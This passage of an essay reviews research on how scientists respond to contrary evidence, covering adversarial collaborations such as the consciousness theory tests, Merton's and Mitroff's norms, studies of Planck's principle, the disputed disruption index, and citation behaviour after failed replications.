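Most of these experiments last an hour or two, and most of the participants are students who will never have to think about the question again. It is therefore unclear how far the results apply to disputes between scientists, which can last a whole career.

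The card task has an answer that people recognise once somebody explains it, which probably accounts for much of the groups' success. Bohr's reply to Einstein's movable slit could also be recognised as right once explained, and it took a day. But no explanation could have shown Kelvin's contemporaries how old the Earth was, and that dispute lasted decades. The students who chose a pilot had all the facts they needed between them, and the experimenters had told them that one candidate was clearly best. Scientists, however, often lack the decisive fact, and nobody can tell them whether it exists.

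Some failures in science do resemble the pilot task. Hardly anyone who relied on von Neumann's proof knew of Hermann's criticism, and Bohm's dissent did not lead them to check the proof. Three students at a table have to answer a dissenter before they can leave, but a scientist can leave a dissenter's paper unread.

Students also have little to lose by changing their minds about an imaginary pilot, while a researcher may have to abandon twenty years of work, so scientists may be more stubborn than these experiments suggest. But scientists are also better trained, have time to check things, and have rivals who will check them if they don't. The experiments are good evidence that disagreement can make people bring out more facts, but we can't infer much from them about how much this matters in a research community.

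Two analyses that combined studies of real teams did not find that teams in general get the benefit from disagreement seen in the laboratory. De Dreu and Weingart found that teams that disagreed more about their work tended to perform worse, with a correlation of about −0.2. This does not prove that disagreement hurt performance, since teams may argue because things are going badly. A larger analysis by Frank de Wit and colleagues in 2012 found almost no overall link.

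### Adversarial collaborations

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what each side predicts. An early example concerned whether people work better when they help to set their own goals. Miriam Erez had found that they do, while Gary Latham had found that it makes little difference. In 1988 they published joint experiments, with their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator. They found that Latham had explained the reasons for the goals he assigned, while Erez had only announced hers, a difference that neither had realised was important.

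A collaboration published in 2023 also uncovered a hidden premise. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that everyday happiness stops rising once income reaches about $75,000 a year, and Matthew Killingsworth had reported in 2021 that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party, and found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy people. The questions in the 2010 study could distinguish degrees of unhappiness but hardly any degrees of happiness. Both sides had assumed that income affects happy and unhappy people in much the same way.

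The largest adversarial collaboration so far is about consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, whose leading proponent is Stanislas Dehaene, we become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, suddenly broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. Proponents call this ignition. According to Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness is the ability of a network to influence itself, and the network responsible is probably at the back of the cortex. Researchers had mostly tested such theories separately. Mudrik (2025) cites a finding that one can predict which theory a study will support from its choice of methods alone.

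Mudrik, Lucia Melloni and Michael Pitts organised the Cogitate Consortium to test the two theories against each other. The consortium's own history of the project, ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, dates the first meeting to March 2018. Dehaene and Tononi helped work out the predictions, which Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) set out before the results appeared, in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature*.

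The 256 participants viewed faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each, and looked for particular ones. Researchers measured brain blood flow in 120 of them and the brain's magnetic fields in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Researchers who favoured neither theory collected and analysed the data. For the first two groups, they used a third of the data to settle their methods and tested the predictions on the rest.

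| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what a person sees? | Mostly at the back of the cortex, and the prefrontal cortex adds nothing | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back reliably showed which way a face was turned |
| What happens while the image stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The prefrontal cortex responds briefly when the image appears and again when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted as long as the image. The prefrontal cortex responded when it appeared but not when it disappeared |
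| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The prefrontal cortex and areas at the back, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither |

Ferrante and colleagues regard the lack of a response when an image disappeared as the most serious problem for global workspace theory. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern. The same analysis found it at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it. For integrated information theory, the worst result was the lack of lasting synchronisation at the back of the brain. The data for that result were weaker, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that the prediction concerned, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. An exploratory measure of how areas work together did find the brief link that global workspace theory predicts, but the researchers had not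 agreed on that measure beforehand.

Each side kept its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory said the results supported their overall claim that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness. They blamed the missing synchronisation on the small number of electrodes, suggested they might have predicted the wrong frequency, and complained that the analysis had not strictly followed the agreed method for choosing electrodes. The other side's response, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, lists the predictions that came true, such as the burst of activity after an image appears. It adds that the experiment used only clearly visible images and so could not test the theory's main claims, which are about how conscious and unconscious processing differ.

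Both responses resemble the students' ratings of the death penalty studies, in that each side accepted the results that suited it and criticized the methods behind the others. The complaint about electrodes is reasonable, and further experiments can check it. The complaint about visible images is weaker, because Dehaene knew the design when he agreed to the predictions. Even if the main claims remain untested, that does not explain why the prediction about the end of the image failed.

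Scientists outside the consortium also disagreed about the project. The New York Times (2025) reports that one of the journal's reviewers, Hakwan Lau, thought the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. He then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that criticised the project and called integrated information theory pseudoscience. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". Lau also doubted that the results had affected the case for either theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* instead attributes the problem to what researchers measure, since other theories make some of the same predictions about the front and back of the cortex.

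Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at Sussex who did not take part, told The New York Times that the most one can hope for is that "other people may change their minds". Mill expected the same of debates in general. The project failed to change the proponents' minds, but it produced two definite predictions that turned out false, data that anyone can reanalyse, and a record of what each side expected before it knew the answer. Without that record, supporters of global workspace theory could more easily have said that they never expected a response when an image disappeared.

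*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from brain areas that electrodes in patients rarely reach. Its co-authors include Tononi and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory. Another consortium, Intrepid, is comparing integrated information theory with two rivals. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes one of its experiments, on the small area of each eye that has no light receptors. Integrated information theory predicts that unusual connections in the brain distort how people experience space there, even without any neural activity. Ferrante and colleagues had no formal way to weigh a success on one prediction against a failure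 on another, but Intrepid's researchers plan to combine the results of all their experiments using a Bayesian method they have described in advance.

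## Records and surveys of how scientists treat contrary evidence

The scientists in the consciousness project agreed beforehand on what each theory predicted. Researchers rarely do this, so finding out how they ordinarily treat contrary evidence requires asking them or looking at what they publish and cite.

### Merton's norms

The best-known account of what scientists expect of one another is *The Normative Structure of Science*, in which the American sociologist Robert Merton (1942) described four norms. Universalism requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, regardless of the claimant's nationality, religion or character. "Communism", by which he meant common ownership of findings, requires them to publish what they discover. The other two, organised scepticism and disinterestedness, are closest to the norm of following the evidence.

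Merton's norm of organised scepticism means temporarily suspending judgement and examining beliefs by empirical and logical criteria. He wrote while the Nazis were promoting "Aryan" science, and his short passage on the norm is mostly about scientists who question what a church, a state or an economic interest would rather leave unexamined. He said little there about how scientists should treat objections to their own theories.

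Merton's norm of disinterestedness concerns how scientists behave rather than their motives, so a scientist who wants only fame can satisfy it. Merton saw no good evidence that scientists are more honest by nature than other people. He thought they behave as if they were disinterested because rivals check their results, so cheating rarely benefits them.

Both norms describe a community more than its members. If one scientist stubbornly defends a theory while her colleagues doubt it, the community as a whole is still sceptical. The norm of following the evidence is stricter because it applies to her too.

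Merton inferred his norms from scientists' habits, their writings and their indignation when somebody breaks a rule. In 1914 ninety-three German scientists and scholars, including the physicist Max Planck, signed a wartime manifesto, and scientists on both sides were soon accusing the enemy's scientists of national bias and dishonesty. Merton pointed out that national bias is a fault only by the standard of universalism, so the people who made these accusations were accepting the norm even while they broke it. This is a good argument that scientists hold the norm, but it cannot show how often they obey it. Merton was also too optimistic about fraud, which he thought was virtually absent from science. *Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?* cites a later analysis of surveys from several fields, in which over 14 per cent of scientists said they had seen serious misconduct by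 colleagues. (The share of scientists who cheat could be much smaller, since one case may have many witnesses.)

### The Moon scientists

The Apollo programme gave Ian Mitroff, a researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, an unusual chance to watch scientists receive new evidence. Many of those due to study the Moon rocks had already published theories about the Moon. *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974) describes the 42 he chose as among the most prestigious. He interviewed them four times over three and a half years, between missions.

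Mitroff, in *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*, reports that virtually all the scientists he interviewed laughed at the idea of the dispassionate, unbiased observer. They told him that scientists look for evidence that favours their own theories, and that if they try to refute anything, it is their opponents' theories. One admitted that people unconsciously give less priority to data that goes against them. Several thought that scientists ought to be committed to their own theories. One said that without bias "a lot of the sides of the argument would never be presented", and others said that nobody would do such difficult work without it. Another said that his public statements were stronger than his beliefs, because people ignore neutral statements.

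Mitroff concluded that each of Merton's norms has an opposing counter-norm that scientists also accept. The counter-norm to organised scepticism is organised dogmatism, the norm that a scientist should believe firmly in his own findings and doubt everyone else's. But the interviews don't support unlimited dogmatism. The scientist who said that people play down unwelcome data also said that a good scientist will change his theory if most of the evidence is against it.

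Mitroff also asked the scientists which of their colleagues were least likely to change their minds because of the Apollo data. They kept naming the same three men, and over three years they saw virtually no shift in any of the three men's positions. They rated the three as biased, aggressive and rather rigid, but more creative and brilliant than the colleague they considered typical. This fits the models in which a community benefits from a few stubborn members, but it is weak evidence for them because it concerns only three people and Mitroff measured their reputations. People with bold theories also have more to defend, so creativity may lead to stubbornness instead of the other way round. Mitroff acknowledged that many of the arguments for commitment might be rationalisations.

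The advocates also did not settle where the Moon came from. Most planetary scientists now think it formed after a body about the size of Mars struck the early Earth. William Hartmann and Donald Davis published a version of this idea in 1975, after Mitroff's interviews had ended.

### What scientists endorse and what they see

Forty-two lunar scientists may not be typical. In 2007 Melissa Anderson, Brian Martinson and Raymond De Vries published a survey of 3,247 scientists with grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The survey asked whether scientists should follow Merton's norms and Mitroff's counter-norms, whether the respondents themselves did, and whether the typical scientist in their field did.

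Most respondents endorsed the norms, but thought their own behaviour fell somewhat short of them and their colleagues' behaviour much further short. On average, they thought the typical scientist followed the counter-norms more than the norms. Scientists who described their field as competitive reported more counter-norm behaviour than those who described theirs as cooperative.

These answers cannot all be accurate. If the respondents are typical of their fields, their descriptions of themselves should roughly match their descriptions of the typical scientist. Either they flatter themselves or they are too harsh on their colleagues, and the survey doesn't show which. People know more about their own conduct but have more reason to excuse it. They are also more likely to notice a colleague who ignores an objection than one who quietly changes her mind.

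The wording of the questions also means that a high score for organised dogmatism doesn't show that scientists ignore contrary evidence. The item for organised scepticism was about considering all new evidence, even if it contradicts one's own work. The item for organised dogmatism was about devoting one's career to promoting one's own most important findings. A scientist can do both, and Mitroff's respondents thought that good ones did.

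Scientists disagree most about disinterestedness. *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* found that early-career physicists, mathematicians and engineers in the 2007 survey supported it strongly, but those in mid-career supported it less. In a survey of British academics it was the least popular norm, and half of the respondents said their personal beliefs influenced them. In a newer survey, *Why researchers cut corners*, researchers answered twenty questions about how scientists should behave. Their answers grouped into universalism, common ownership and organised scepticism, but disinterestedness did not emerge as a separate norm. This may not contradict Merton, who thought disinterestedness depended on colleagues checking one another's work. But the results suggest that scientists agree more easily on how to treat evidence than on what should motivate them.

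### Planck's remark

If scientists are as attached to their theories as the Moon scientists thought, new theories may not be accepted until those scientists die. Planck, who introduced the quantum in 1900, wrote in his scientific autobiography that a new truth wins by outliving the people who reject it, not by persuading them, while younger scientists are used to it from the start.

In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's claim that a new theory prevails because its opponents die, by studying British scientists who were active when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Within ten years, about three-quarters had accepted that species evolve, far too soon for deaths to explain it. Those who still rejected evolution were on average about ten years older than those who accepted it, so Planck was partly right. But age explained less than a tenth of the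 variation in who accepted the theory, because both groups included many young and many old scientists. Older scientists who accepted it took no longer to do so than younger ones.

Later studies also counted against Planck's principle. Age made little difference to whether economic historians took up statistical methods, and Peter Messeri found in 1988 that older geologists had accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. Hugo Mercier, one of the psychologists who proposed that reasoning evolved for persuasion, was asked which scientific idea was ready for retirement and named Planck's view, in *Planck's Cynical View Of Scientific Change* (2014). Hektoen International cites the philosopher Brad Wray, who calls Planck's principle a myth.

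All these tests concern famous theories that won, and a scientist who rejects such a theory loses a great deal by doing so. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, suspected that established scientists have more influence over ordinary research, where no overwhelming new truth compels agreement. They identified 12,935 leading American life scientists and found 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

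To define the field each scientist worked in, they took every paper the scientist published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. An algorithm that compares articles by their words and subject keywords then found other articles on the same topic. This produced 3,076 narrow subfields, typically with about 60 articles each by the year of the death. For comparison, they took papers from the same journal and year whose senior author was a leading scientist still living, and matched them for the author's age and the number of co-authors and citations. This gave 31,142 comparison subfields. The two groups of subfields grew at similar rates until the deaths.

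| Articles in the subfield | Change after the death, relative to comparison subfields |
|---|---|
| All articles | +5% (could be chance) |
| By the dead scientist's former collaborators | −21% |
| By everyone else | +9% |
| By everyone else, among the most cited 1% of articles for their year | +38% |
| By everyone else, among the least cited quarter | −3% (could be chance) |
| By everyone else, citing the dead scientist's work | +8% |
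| By everyone else, not citing it | +16% |

Although collaborators cut back sharply, the total number of articles rose slightly, because collaborators had written only about a ninth of them. The newcomers were mostly people who had hardly worked in the subfield before, not the dead scientist's rivals. They worked on the subfield's central questions using newer ideas from elsewhere. They did not write more papers overall, so they must have written less on other subjects, and Azoulay and colleagues decline to say whether science as a whole gained.

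The comparison makes it likely that the deaths caused these changes, but a death frees funding and attention, breaks up a group of collaborators, and removes one scientist's opinions all at once. The eminent scientists do not seem to have blocked newcomers directly, since only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH funding panel in their last five years, and only three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. The increase was about 18 per cent where the dead scientist had received more NIH funding than most of the others, and about 1 per cent where the scientist had received less. Where the remaining collaborators sat on funding panels, outsiders may not have moved in at all.

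The data do not show that the scientists who died had ignored contrary evidence. Outsiders might avoid a subject because someone very good already works on it, even if that person would welcome criticism. Most of the effect also came from scientists who died relatively young, and the deaths of older scientists made little difference, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Planck's remark.

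### Ageing scientists and a disputed measure

In May 2026, a larger study in *Science* brought Planck's remark back into the news. Lingfei Wu of the University of Pittsburgh and his colleagues analysed the careers of 12.5 million scientists. According to Pittwire (2026), the university's news service, the papers a scientist cites become about a month older on average for each year the scientist ages. The paper that scientists cite most often typically appeared two years before their own first publication. By comparing early drafts with published versions, the team also found that older reviewers push authors towards older literature. As scientists age, their own papers become less "disruptive" but better at combining existing ideas.

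The meaning of "disruptive" is the weak point. The researchers sort later papers into those that cite only the paper in question (i of them), those that cite both it and the works in its reference list (j), and those that cite only the works in its reference list (k). The score is

D = (i − j)/(i + j + k)

A high score on the disruption index means that later researchers cite the paper but no longer cite the work it was based on. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that this describes a change in reference lists, not in ideas. If the index counts only three later papers, and two of them cite the paper without its references, the paper scores 0.33, but that does not make it a breakthrough.

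Larrègue and Gingras also looked up countries that the original paper left unnamed in its chart. By this measure, the most disruptive science comes from Iraq, where 57.5 per cent of papers have a positive score, and Nigeria, with 56 per cent. China has 26.9 per cent, although scientists in all three countries have had careers of about the same length. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that authors in small or poorly funded research systems may cite differently, for instance by replacing well-known international papers with local ones. Their criticism also weakens Azoulay and colleagues' finding that the newcomers did not radically disrupt the subfields they entered, because that finding relies on the same kind of index.

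Even if the measure were sound, citing older work is not the same as avoiding contrary views, since an old paper may contain the best objection to a new one. The University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* mentions a more ordinary explanation, that senior scientists spend their time on administration and have less time to read.

Pittwire compares the ageing scientists to Einstein, who became a "gatekeeper" after his revolutionary youth and spent his later career opposing quantum mechanics. Einstein is a poor example because he was 56 when he published the 1935 argument that eventually led to Bell's theorem. Anyone who judged that paper by its citations in 1960 would have missed its importance.

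### Beliefs before and after a replication

From about 2011, large projects repeated well-known psychology experiments and many of the results failed to reappear, which gave psychologists good reason to revise their beliefs. *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies* (2021), by Alexander McDiarmid, Alexa Tullett and colleagues, used four of these projects to observe scientists changing their minds. Research psychologists estimated the size of each effect before the replication and again after seeing the result.

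The psychologists changed their estimates by about as much as they had predicted. Those with a personal stake in an effect revised no less than others. Unlike the students in the death penalty experiments, they did not become more critical of a replication when its result threatened their existing beliefs. But they revised less than they should have if they trusted the results.

An invented example shows what that means. Suppose that a psychologist expects an effect of 0.4, give or take 0.2, and a very large replication finds 0, give or take 0.05. Bayes' rule weights each figure by one over the square of its uncertainty, so her new estimate should be

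0.4 × 25/(25 + 400) ≈ 0.02

If she moves only to 0.2, she is treating a study of thousands of people as no more precise than her own guess. She may have a reason, such as a suspicion that the replication used the wrong kind of participants. The scientists in this study could not avoid seeing the results, so it tests whether they revise their beliefs when shown evidence, but not whether they look for evidence themselves. They had also volunteered for research on belief, and probably knew that a good scientist is supposed to update.

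Scientists who lose confidence in their own findings often don't say so publicly. Julia Rohrer, Warren Tierney and colleagues invited psychologists to declare that they no longer trusted one of their own published findings, because of a mistake for which they took responsibility. Their Loss-of-Confidence Project, published in 2021, collected only 13 statements. They also ran an anonymous survey of researchers in several fields, and 44 per cent of the 315 who answered said that they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. Fewer than one in five of those said that their loss of confidence was on the public record. Researchers who had lost confidence in a finding may have been more likely to answer, so 44 per cent may be too high, but this would less easily explain why so few had made their doubts public. A scientist who privately gives up a finding has followed the evidence,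 but colleagues who still rely on her paper don't benefit.

Authors seldom concede in public when criticised. In 2022 Tom Hardwicke and colleagues examined 330 leading journals and found that 63 per cent accepted published criticism of their articles, often with a limit of about 1,000 words and a deadline of a few months. In a sample of 2,066 articles from those journals, only 39 had attracted formal criticism. The authors replied to 44 of the 58 critiques, and in 41 of the replies they said that their conclusions were unchanged. Some were surely right, since critics make mistakes too, but it is unlikely that nearly all were.

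### What scientists go on citing

Scientists rarely state their beliefs in print, so researchers often study citations instead. In 2022 Paul von Hippel tracked citations to 98 psychology papers that a large project published in 2015 had tried to replicate. Papers whose results failed to replicate lost only 5 to 9 per cent of their citations relative to papers whose results held up, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 3 per cent of the articles that cited the original studies also cited the replication.

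A citation count doesn't distinguish citations that endorse a paper from those that attack it or mention it out of habit. Hardwicke and colleagues therefore read the articles that cited four famous psychology findings, each of which a large replication had strongly contradicted. They reported in 2021 that favourable citations fell slightly after the replications and unfavourable ones rose slightly. Most of the articles did not mention the replication. Among those that mentioned it and still cited the original favourably, about half explicitly defended the original.

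Those who defended the original paper answered the evidence against it, so they were not avoiding contrary views. The others may have known about the replication and left it out, or may never have heard of it. Both count as avoiding contrary views, but a search engine that showed replications next to the original paper would help only the people who had not heard of them.

The neurologist Steven Greenberg traced how omissions of contrary evidence built up around the claim that a protein called beta amyloid injures the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a wasting disease. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009) maps 242 papers that concerned this claim and the 675 citations among them. Ten of the early papers reported relevant laboratory data. Four supported the claim and six weakened or contradicted it, but the four supporting papers received 94 per cent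 of the citations to these ten. Review articles with no data of their own then amplified the claim by citing those four, and some authors cited a hypothesis as if it were an established fact.

Each author in such a chain may only have trusted a colleague's summary. The result resembles what the propagandist achieves in Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner's model, though no propagandist was needed here. But Greenberg chose one small field and worked on the disease himself, so we cannot infer from his study how common the problem is.

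### Conclusions that people keep to themselves

Some evidence never reaches the literature because scientists fear the reaction. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues interviewed 41 professors in 2021 and used their answers to list ten conclusions that people in the field might consider taboo. They then surveyed 470 professors, and for each conclusion some were completely certain that it was true and others that it was false. Those more confident that the taboo conclusions were true reported censoring themselves more. Tenured professors reported as much self-censorship as untenured ones. Most respondents opposed suppressing research on moral grounds.

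If the professors' reports are accurate, anyone who judges opinion in the field by what people say aloud will underestimate how many accept these conclusions. This doesn't show whether the conclusions are true. Clark and colleagues say their data cannot resolve the disagreements, and a professor who keeps quiet about a belief may have little evidence for it. But her colleagues then can't correct her if she is wrong or learn from her if she is right. Self-reports are also unreliable here, since people who feel silenced may exaggerate how much they hold back, and people who silence others may not notice.

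### Whether the norm speeds progress

None of these studies links the norm to faster progress, and it seems nobody has published one that does. Anderson and her colleagues measured what scientists think of the norm, but not how quickly their fields advanced. Azoulay and colleagues counted highly cited papers, which is closer to measuring progress, but they didn't measure whether anyone followed the evidence. *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* comes nearest, by comparing researchers' commitment to Merton's norms with how often they engaged in questionable practices. But avoiding those practices is at most a means to progress, and the study measured commitment by asking people how scientists should behave.

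A direct test would need a group of scientists who began to follow the norm more closely for a reason unrelated to the state of their field. Surveys comparing open-minded fields with dogmatic ones would not be enough, because scientists in a field that is advancing quickly see more new evidence and so have more reason to change their minds. Von Hippel recommends that journals require authors to cite replications alongside the original findings. If journals adopted this rule at different times, researchers could compare the fields affected early with those affected late, much as Azoulay and colleagues compared subfields that had lost a leading scientist with subfields that had not.
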